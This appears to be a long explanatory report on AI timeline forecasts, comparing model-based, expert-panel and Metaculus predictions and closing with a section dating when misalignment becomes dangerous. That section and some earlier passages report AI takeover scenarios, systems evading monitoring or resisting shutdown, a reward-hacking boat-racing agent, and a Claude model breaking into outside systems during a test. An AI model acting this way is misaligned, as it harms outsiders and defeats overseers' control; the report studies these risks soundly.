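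Leaving surprises out of a forecast tends to make its date too early if they can delay events by more than they can speed them up. A writer affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argued in a response to *AI 2027* that delays can be much larger. A war over Taiwan or a strict law could delay AI by years, while a breakthrough in hardware would speed it up by less. In the writer's modal timeline, humans lost control of the Earth mostly in 2028, slightly later than in the scenario, but the writer put the median at around 2030 or 2031. The writer also said that nobody involved was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years.

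### Adjusting the model by hand

A model's range of dates reflects only the uncertainties its builders thought to include. The AI Futures Project's forecasters therefore adjust their model's output using their own judgement and publish the result as a second distribution, which they call their all-things-considered view.

In August, Lifland moved his date for the Automated Coder later, mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and because it treated data too simply. He guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen the wait a little, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes than in 2025 because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly.

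He argued that such an allowance was worth making because it had worked before. The model behind *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he thought his date looked better than the model's. Three months later, he and his colleagues were forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. Such a system would have to be able to replace a company's coders, so if that forecast is right, the model's date was too late and his adjustment increased the error.

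Brendan Halstead adjusted his model's estimates more explicitly. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. The second reduction roughly doubles the chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%.

One way to judge whether the cut is reasonable is to ask what doubts would produce it. Halstead's numbers are about what he would get by giving the model 80% of the weight and the other 20% to a rival view in which the Automated Coder has a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035:

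0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

A one-in-five chance that the whole approach is badly wrong seems modest for a model of something that has never happened. A reader who trusts the model less can give it less weight.

Halstead gave specific reasons for both later and earlier dates. He worried that poor judgement and misalignment could become the main limit on how useful AI is for coding, which would slow the uplift trend. But he also thought the model's inputs were out of date, and he now expected more spending on computing power than they assumed. He wrote that unknown factors should move the median later, but it isn't obvious why. A model can omit things that speed up progress as easily as things that slow it down. Projects often run late, but that pattern may not hold for AI, which has recently been arriving sooner than expected.

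He adjusted the model's TED-AI forecast in the other direction because he thought that automated hardware research, which the model omits, would make a gap of more than five years between the Automated Coder and TED-AI quite unlikely. He gave each simulation a maximum gap, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In January, Lifland had similarly put his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's and his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo made the smallest change in August, moving the Automated Coder one month earlier because events were keeping up fairly well with *AI 2027*.

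Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November, as METR's estimate implies. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, and METR's estimate could be wrong, but the result suggests that the model assigned too little probability to such fast progress. A wider distribution, with more probability at both ends, would have helped, but moving every date later would not have.

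The project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they need adjusting to predict what will actually happen. In December, Oscar combined the project's November forecasts with estimates from professional forecasters at the Swift Centre in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Allowing for deliberate slowdowns made the median for TED-AI seven to nine months later. His calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far. If governments need several years to agree on one, it will delay the earliest dates less and the later ones more.

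### Expert panels and forecasting sites

The AI Futures Project is a small group whose members read the same evidence and talk to each other. A forecaster can check the group's dates against those of people who don't build forecasting models.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

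The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The often-quoted 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including it would put the overall median in the late 2050s and the chance of agreement by 2039 at about 20%. These figures are rough because the medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

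The panel's definition is strict, but that probably doesn't explain most of its gap with the AI Futures Project. TED-AI has to equal the very best experts, which takes more skill than beating the 90th percentile. The panel's definition adds a price limit, a product on the market and enough time for several hundred people to recognise it. These requirements could plausibly add a few years after TED-AI, but hardly twenty. Most of the panel must therefore expect the underlying ability to arrive much later than the AI Futures Project does.

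Experts in the same survey gave higher probabilities when asked about AI's effects instead of its abilities. They used a scale of technological importance on which electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, they gave AI a 24% chance of ending up at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of ending up at level 10. The total chance of AI being at least as important as agriculture is therefore 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Some of the difference comes from comparing averages with medians, but many experts seem to think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. A planner who cares about transformation should not treat 2050 as the experts' date for it.

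The panel's next two surveys covered risks and benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. All three surveys took place before METR's November report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months.

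Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Its forecasters don't trade, although people often list it with prediction markets. In early 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had a combined median of 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The median had moved only seven months later, but the range had narrowed by about three years, with less probability on both very early and very late dates.

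Its medians for other milestones can't simply be added together, because the distributions are very skewed. The median date for a "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and the median wait from there to superintelligence was 28 months, with the middle half of that distribution running from 8 months to 117. Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. If the wait for weakly general AI and the wait from there to superintelligence are independent and roughly lognormal, the median date for superintelligence is around early 2032, after the first general AI.

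### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks forecasters should spread probability over a wide range of years, because informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. A narrow forecast implies that people with similar knowledge and ability have little chance of having a more accurate view. He considers it a mistake to argue about whether timelines are short or long. He also points out that many well-known forecasters have broad distributions, so their public argument exaggerates how much they disagree.

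*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied the forecasts of 339 experts and found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Someone who gives every expert equal weight should therefore have about twice the variance of a typical expert. In the lognormal example, doubling the variance raises σ from 0.8 to 1.13. The 80% range widens from 1.8–13.9 years to 1.2–21.3 years, and the mode falls from 2.6 years to 1.4. This is only an illustration, because the panel's result covers all its questions and not just AGI.

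Taking disagreement seriously therefore doesn't mean splitting the difference. It gives more weight to next year as well as to the 2040s.

The argument is weaker if the experts have different evidence. METR's staff saw internal Anthropic data that almost nobody else on any panel has seen, and someone who has studied such data has a reason to trust her own view over an average that includes people who haven't. Ord's essay used a forecast by Kokotajlo with a median of 2030, which Kokotajlo has since moved earlier. If other forecasters have moved in the same direction, a fair mixture of forecasts would now put more probability on the next two years than Ord's did. But unpublished evidence does little to help an outsider decide whom to believe, so for her the case for a broad distribution is as strong as it was.

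Ord also objects to single dates because people misinterpret them. If a forecaster says "four years", almost everyone will understand something like three to five, though she may have meant anything from one year to twenty-five. When a named year passes without the predicted event, the public may decide that the concern was mistaken. Ord expects some of this in 2027, even though *AI 2027* never said that arrival that year was more likely than not.

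### Which date to plan around

The best date to use depends on what happens if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a government is preparing safeguards, and each year they are late costs L while each year they are ready too soon costs E. The expected cost is lowest if it chooses a target date for which

chance that AI arrives before the target = E ÷ (E + L)

If being ready a year late does as much harm as being ready a year early, the government should aim for the median year, which leaves a 50% chance of being late. If a year late does nine times as much harm, it should aim for the 10th percentile, which in the lognormal example cuts the time available from 5 years to 1.8. Safeguards against dangerous misalignment should be ready by an early percentile, because people may have no chance to fix the problem afterwards.

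The mode is the right choice only when a near miss is no better than a large one. An organisation that has to choose one detailed scenario for an exercise might reasonably set it in the most likely year, as *AI 2027* did. Basing a budget on that year would be foolish, because it has only about a 14% chance of being right in the example. The mean is useful for estimating running costs. A standby team that costs $1 million a year until the AI arrives will cost $6.9 million on average, although there are even odds that it will cost less than $5 million.

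Most organisations can do more than one thing, and Ord recommends a mix of projects suited to early and late arrival. He wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, since the world would be least ready then. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on early arrival and neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as building a research field or training students.

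Ord uses the example of a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and he would choose it over a project with an immediate benefit if the book's benefit were at least 1.25 times as large. If the chance were 50%, as in the lognormal example, the benefit would have to be twice as large. Ord adds that early work on AI safety has an extra advantage because few people do it now. Even so, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time.

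A broad distribution doesn't justify planning around whichever date in the range is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Planners also can't wait for forecasters to agree, since that may not happen until transformative AI has arrived.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would force a change of plan. They suggest that planners who assume longer timelines reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. AI has arguably met the first condition for software that is easy to check. Multiplying Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon by Redwood Research's factor of 20 for such software gives six working weeks. An agency that adopted this test at the start of 2026 should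 already be reviewing its plans.

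## Why some forecasts say one year and others three to five

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November he and his co-authors all thought one would probably arrive during 2027. Lifland and colleagues cited METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason. Others who read the same report still expect to wait three to five years, or much longer.

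### The case for 2027

The November forecast also gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

Earlier forecasters had to guess when AI would start to greatly speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues think METR has now measured this, and they take its report to mean that AI already makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. As recently as August, they thought events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

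In their simplest argument, they estimate how good AI's research taste is today and assume it keeps improving at its recent pace, without an intelligence explosion. They find that it would be good enough for a Superhuman AI Researcher before the end of 2027. Any extra speed-up from AI would bring the date forward. They also tried several other methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
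|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
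| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The fourth method extends a recent trend in which each extra point on the capability index has multiplied uplift by more than earlier points did. If staff reports of past uplift are accurate, the method gives a date of December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole speed-up happened in twelve months, so growth is steeper and the date is July.

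Only one method gives a date after 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods overlap. The first is a simplified version of the last, and most of the others rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic and its staff. If AI's real contribution is closer to 1.3x than 1.7x, most of these dates are too early for the same reason.

### Keeping only the simulations that match

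The February 2027 date comes from a step called conditioning. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. When METR's estimate came in that high, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its input ranges, threw out the simulations that didn't match the estimate, and looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in the rest. Out of 10,000 simulations, for example, fewer than 400 might remain, and in half of those the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by February 2027.

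This date is earlier than the straight-line date because AI keeps adding to the speed-up in the simulations. The simulated AI also tends to start with better research taste. In the median case, its taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026.

The group then added a second requirement, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026, which moved the dates later. Most simulations that matched only the November figure had been growing faster than that, so it removed many of the fastest-growing ones.

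Conditioning is a standard way to learn from evidence, but here it treats a rough estimate almost as a known fact. Suppose METR's findings are five times as likely when the true figure is at least 1.7x as when it is lower. A 4% chance that the figure is at least 1.7x then rises to only 17%, or to 45% if the findings are twenty times as likely. Someone who trusted the August model would need very strong evidence before using only the fastest 4% of its simulations.

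The model's 4% was probably too low, which is a reason to distrust its next predictions. A simulation can reach 1.7x because its AI is close to replacing researchers, or because AI that only assists researchers helps more than expected. In the second case, a company could be at 1.7x and still be years from a Superhuman AI Researcher. Anthropic's AI still can't do the most important parts of training without people, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

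They also published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their overall forecast of "likely in 2027" is more cautious than the February date, and the straight-line method supports it better.

### Paul Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but he gives his forecasts as a private citizen. In an interview published on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slowed down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

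One in three is a very high chance for a system much more dangerous than a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it still means he thinks such a system probably won't exist within a year. If the chance stayed at one in three for each further year, his median would be about 1.7 years away, in the summer of 2028.

Two other estimates from the same month are easy to confuse with this one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported Christiano's estimate for an actual takeover, which is lower because a system able to overthrow a government might not try or might fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised him as giving a 50% chance, with no one-year deadline, of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

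Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Like the AI Futures Project, he is forecasting what happens if people ignore his advice.

### The case for three to five years

Dwarkesh Patel used to be one of the better-known sceptics of short timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expects it by 2030. He had watched AI advance in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, and came to think it would make similar progress in AI research.

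Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks automated research will then speed up progress so much that AI equal to the best experts in every field will soon follow, and he considers 2027 plausible even for this second step. What he calls superintelligence is therefore close to TED-AI, and "by 2030" is closer to a date by which he would be surprised not to see it than to his best guess.

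A reader called Jim objected that he uses AI every day in a real job and sees nothing like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed with much of the objection. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI becoming good at AI research and then using that ability to fix its own weaknesses, which doesn't require today's models to be good at Jim's job.

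Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached similar dates by a different method. In April 2026 his median for the full automation of AI research was about early 2031, and he gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by mid-2028. He was already coming to expect faster progress. According to Redwood Research, one of his errors was expecting AI's time horizon to be only about 4 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, rather than about 20 times as long.

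Greenblatt's April dates are too old to compare with the AI Futures Project's November dates. He had said that a real 4x uplift at Anthropic would shorten his median time to the Automated Coder to about 1.3 years, and METR's main estimate implies nearly that much uplift if experiment compute stayed on trend. Counting 1.3 years from November 2026 gives early 2028. If much of the acceleration came from extra experiment compute, his earlier dates need to move much less.

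The trends available before November mostly pointed to the same few years. The uplift trend gave May 2028 for the Automated Coder, and time horizons gave dates from late 2027 to early 2030, depending on the doubling time. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A forecaster who trusts these trends and allows a year or two after automated coding will expect TED-AI between 2029 and 2031.

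### Why the odds may fall after 2030

Some people who expect transformative AI within five years also think that if it doesn't arrive by then, it could take much longer. AI has improved quickly partly because companies have spent several times more on computing power each year, and they can't keep increasing their spending that fast.

Money is one limit. In April 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year, which would bring it to about $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. Two more years of the same growth would bring it to $10 trillion, around a third of US GDP. Even the fivefold growth at the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range would give $2.5 trillion by the end of 2028. Revenue growth has to slow, and companies can't increase spending much faster than revenue for long, because investors eventually want their money back.

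Power and chip supply set limits too. A one-gigawatt training site uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the power needed tripled every year, the site would need 81 gigawatts after four years. Chipmakers can switch existing production lines to AI chips, but once they run out of lines to switch, they need new factories, which take years to build.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks a milestone needs up to ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, and considers every amount in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows tenfold each year through 2030, she should give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each of those years. If growth then drops to 2.5-fold a year, the chance falls to about 4% for each later year.

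Her median is mid-2033, compared with the end of 2031 if growth never slowed. Her forecast changes more if 2030 ends without the milestone. She then has 60% of her original probability left, spread thinly over the years ahead, and her new median is mid-2038.

The date of the slowdown is uncertain. In a January forum discussion, one participant thought an AI company earning around $1 trillion a year could make training systems of 20 to 50 gigawatts likely between 2030 and 2035, which would extend the rapid growth by several years. A slowdown in construction also matters less if AI is already doing much of the work of improving software.

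Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He expected the main sources of progress, including larger training runs and reinforcement learning, to keep working through 2028, and they were still working in October 2026. This supports the first half of the argument. The second half, about what happens to AI progress when spending grows more slowly, remains untested.

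The compute argument explains why a forecaster might put a lot of probability on the next four years and much less on the following four. It gives no reason to think 2029 is more likely than 2027, because spending is growing quickly in both years.

### Mowshowitz's position and the longer forecasts

Zvi Mowshowitz falls between the two groups, but much closer to the first. In his post of 18 November, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody tried to slow down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His median is therefore probably early or mid-2028.

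He thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

Toby Ord expects a longer wait. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July that his median for transformative AI was 2038, and that using AI to do AI research probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. Even if it did, he thinks the resulting system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, able to learn faster than anyone but lacking the experience to run a large company, because some of that experience comes only from living through events. He guessed that getting from great intelligence to senior-level performance could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

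That argument works better for a forecast of economic change than for a forecast of danger. An AI might run Apple badly and still be excellent at breaking into computers. Ord's definition of transformative AI covers both economic change and danger. He said he couldn't rule out Kokotajlo's nine months.

### Where the gap comes from

Much of the difference between forecasts of one year and forecasts of three to five years has little to do with how fast AI is improving. The table shows roughly how large each source of disagreement is, based on forecasts already described.

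| Source of the gap | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Different event | Automated Coder to TED-AI, at the start of 2026 | About 1 year for Kokotajlo, 3 years for Lifland |
| Different statistic | Lifland's 10th percentile and median for the Automated Coder, August 2026 | About 2.5 years |
| Different present speed-up | Coding uplift of 8x or 1.5x in the simple uplift model | 19 months |
| Different bottlenecks | Ord's delay between high intelligence and senior-level skill | 6 months to 20 years |
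| Different assumption about slowdowns | Allowing for deliberate slowdowns before TED-AI | 7 to 9 months |

These overlap, so they can't be added together. For instance, someone who thinks present uplift is low will often also think bottlenecks are severe.

Patel and the AI Futures Project are perhaps a year apart on when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. The project's headline date of 2027 is for that milestone, and Patel expects something similar within a couple of years. The gap looks like about three years if you compare the project's "in 2027" with Patel's "by 2030". For TED-AI, the project gives a 35–65% chance by the end of 2027 and Patel calls 2027 plausible, so their views could be closer than they sound.

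The choice of statistic can hide agreement as well. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these ranges for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three agreed closely about how soon it could happen. Their 10th percentiles were within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles were up to forty years apart. That disagreement would have mattered little to a government deciding when to have emergency plans ready, but a lot to a university deciding whether to start a ten-year research programme.

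Different assumptions about slowdowns are only a minor reason the forecasts differ so far. They could become a major reason if governments act on forecasts like these, because an agreement to stop AI development for several years would widen the gap between conditional and unconditional dates well beyond nine months.

### Comparing forecasts of the same event

A fair comparison asks for the probability of one event by one date. The next table does this for two pairs of forecasts.

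| Event | Forecaster | Probability | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 | AI Futures Project | Above 50% | 10 November 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 | Mowshowitz | Somewhat below 50% | 18 November 2026 |
| Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | Kokotajlo | Above 50% | 27 November 2026 |
| Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | Ege Erdil, AI researcher | About 20% | 27 November 2026 |

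The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz hardly disagree. If the AI Futures Project means 60% and Mowshowitz means 45%, nothing they could observe in a single year would show who was better calibrated.

When Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, their probabilities for the same event by the same deadline differed by 30 percentage points or somewhat more. Erdil gave it a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if Erdil is right would therefore raise Erdil's probability to 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which makes their forecasts look more than a decade apart, but both agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

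Forecasters still disagree mainly about how quickly AI that is very good at AI research would pick up the skills it lacks. They also disagree about how much AI speeds up that research today.

### Has the date kept receding?

Critics often complain that the date predicted in AI forecasts stays the same number of years away. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to check this. The dates below are medians unless the table gives a probability. Those before November come from the project's records and quarterly updates.

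| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | January 2030 or later |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
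| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | 35–65% by end of 2027, across the group | 35–65% by end of 2027, across the group |

The group had not yet defined the Automated Coder in April 2025. Lifland's entry for a Superhuman AI Researcher in August follows from the definition, because such a system must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

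The critics had a point for one year. In both April 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo thought TED-AI was about three years away. Between those dates, his median moved almost three years later in nine months. It has since moved earlier, and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence the following year.

Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's forecast date has been fairly stable. In November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030, about nine years away. If it had stayed nine years away, the date would now be 2035 or 2036. His AGI median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, so the wait shortened by two years. He then moved the median later, partly because gains from larger training runs had slowed and partly because Lifland and a colleague had persuaded him with a new forecasting method.

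If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and TED-AI follows soon after, the date he predicted before any of the elaborate models existed will have been more accurate than the ones he published with them. That would be slight evidence against the models, though one forecaster's early success could easily be luck.

Lifland's AGI median was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. All five revisions moved the date earlier. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her probability for a fixed year will move next, because if she expected it to rise, she should raise it now. This pattern suggests Lifland was adjusting too little each time. His next two revisions moved the date later, to 2033 and then 2035, and those now look like mistakes as well.

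The table also gives a reason to be careful with the November dates. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by at least two years in under three months, mainly because of one report, and a correction to that report could move the median back just as quickly.

### Did people update too late or too far?

Mowshowitz thinks many people shortened their timelines in November because they had failed to do so several months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing fast internal progress, so on this view METR's report contained less news than the reaction to it suggests.

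The recent record gives him some support. *Hurtling through 2026* reviewed forecasts its author had made in mid-January. One of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, already looked wrong five months before the year ended, though on closer inspection the author found the case more ambiguous. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters and the general public had been the most sluggish, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months was usually a better estimate.

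Applying that rule loosely to a one-year forecast gives a range of one to three years, which covers most of the gap between the two camps. But the rule is about company leaders, and about events much smaller than the automation of AI research.

Karthik Tadepalli makes the opposite complaint. He first wrote a largely favourable explanation of METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it after more thought and new evidence. He calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". People posted about feeling physically ill when METR's report came out. Someone who sharply shortens her timelines because Anthropic seems to be accelerating should lengthen them at least a little when Google DeepMind catches up, or when OpenAI's researchers place only a modest value on the newest AI.

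Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different people. Someone who still had a median of 2040 in October had ignored a lot of evidence and was overdue for a large change. Someone who had followed the companies' reports closely and then moved from 2030 to 2027 in a week was relying heavily on a number that METR thought could be as low as 1.3x.

### What to watch in 2027

Waiting to see whether a Superhuman AI Researcher appears is a slow and weak test of a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 60% chance in 2027 and another gives it 25%. The first then expects a year without one with 40% probability and the second with 75%. That is less than a twofold difference, so if none appeared, the first forecaster could easily say she was unlucky. The intermediate steps toward one are more informative.

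The filtered version of the AI Futures Model makes the earliest prediction, with a Superhuman AI Researcher existing by February in half of its simulations. If the leading company still depends on its human researchers in the summer, and models are still improving at around twice the old pace, that prediction was probably too early. The same evidence would not count against the straight-line forecast until about September. If progress has instead reached three or four times the old pace by then, people who expect three to five years should move their forecasts much closer to the AI Futures Project's.

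OpenAI could repeat the survey in which researchers said how much of their headcount they would trade for frontier AI. This comes close to measuring the milestone directly, because a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. A rise in the answers from 40% to 90% would favour the one-year view, while answers that stayed near 40% as benchmark scores improved with each new model would favour a longer wait. Researchers would need to compare every new model with the same older model, or the answers wouldn't show a trend.

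Published figures on experiment compute would also help. If Anthropic's experiment compute had stayed close to its earlier trend, the November dates would look sounder. If it had doubled relative to that trend, the company may find the next doubling much harder to afford.

People who expect a decade or more could be right even if AI research is largely automated in 2027. That depends on how soon the AI systems doing that research also become expert in work where feedback takes months, such as managing an organisation. If the systems master AI research but improve only slowly at other work, Ord's and Erdil's dates will look more plausible.

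Some impressive achievements would be very weak evidence for short timelines, because people with long timelines expect them too. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Before shortening a timeline because of an achievement, it is worth checking whether people with long timelines had predicted it.

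## Dating the point at which misalignment becomes dangerous

The forecasts so far estimate when AI will gain certain capabilities. For misalignment to be dangerous on a large scale, an AI must be capable enough, have aims or habits that its developers would reject, get an opportunity to act on them, and succeed before anyone stops it. These conditions may be met at different times, so the danger needs its own forecast.

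### Four conditions multiplied together

The chance that all four conditions hold by some date is a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions already hold:

P(harm) = P(capable) × P(misaligned, if capable) × P(opportunity, if capable and misaligned) × P(not stopped, if all the others hold)

The next table applies this to a permanent loss of human control. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and only the first condition changes over time.

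| By the end of | Capable enough | Misaligned | Has the opportunity | Not stopped | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 2029 | 60% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 7% |
| 2035 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 11% |

The last column never reaches 50%, so this forecaster has no median year for losing control. Her median year for the first condition falls before the end of 2029. She expects the critical period, when AI first becomes able to cause irreversible harm if misaligned, to begin then. Someone who says that AI will become dangerous in three years may mean only that this period will begin, and may think a catastrophe unlikely. Paul Christiano, for example, gave one chance in three to a powerful enough system within a year but about 10% to an actual takeover, which puts his other three conditions together at roughly 30%.

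Figures for ordinary AI can be misleading in the later columns. Companies stop most misbehaving systems today, but a system able to take control would be better at avoiding notice. Raising "not stopped" from 30% to 60% doubles the result. The conditions can also share a cause. A company in a hurry may spend less time on both alignment and monitoring, so poor monitoring is more likely than average in a world with a misaligned AI.

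The "not stopped" condition also has to cover every dangerous system, not just a typical one. If there are ten such systems and people have an independent 95% chance of stopping each, the chance that they stop all ten is only about 60%. In a long chain of conditions, cautious-sounding figures at every step can also multiply to a tiny total that the forecaster never meant to endorse. She can check for this by directly estimating how likely things are to go well and seeing whether the two answers add up to 100%.

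### Before or after transformative AI

The critical period could begin while the economy still looks much as it does now. A company might have a Superhuman AI Researcher that outmatched the company's security team before most employers had bought any product based on it. Breaking into computers and hiding the evidence doesn't depend on customers, regulators or new factories.

Misalignment could also become dangerous only after transformative AI arrives. Many specialised systems might do most of the world's research under close human supervision, and economic growth might rise sharply, without any of them being able to resist a shutdown. The danger would then begin when a more general system replaced them, or when people had got used to approving work they no longer read.

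When a forecast requires AI to be both transformative and dangerous, its date is the later of the two. Toby Ord's median of 2038 is for an AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is also doubling the rate of progress. His median for an AI that meets the takeover condition, whether or not it is doubling the rate of progress, can't be later than 2038 and could be much earlier.

### Three thresholds

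People who ask when misalignment will become dangerous may have any of three thresholds in mind.

| Threshold | Early example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People can observe misaligned behaviour | An AI in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race | About a decade ago |
| Misaligned behaviour harms outsiders | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test | January 2026 |
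| Misalignment could cost humans control | None known | Apparently not passed by December 2026 |

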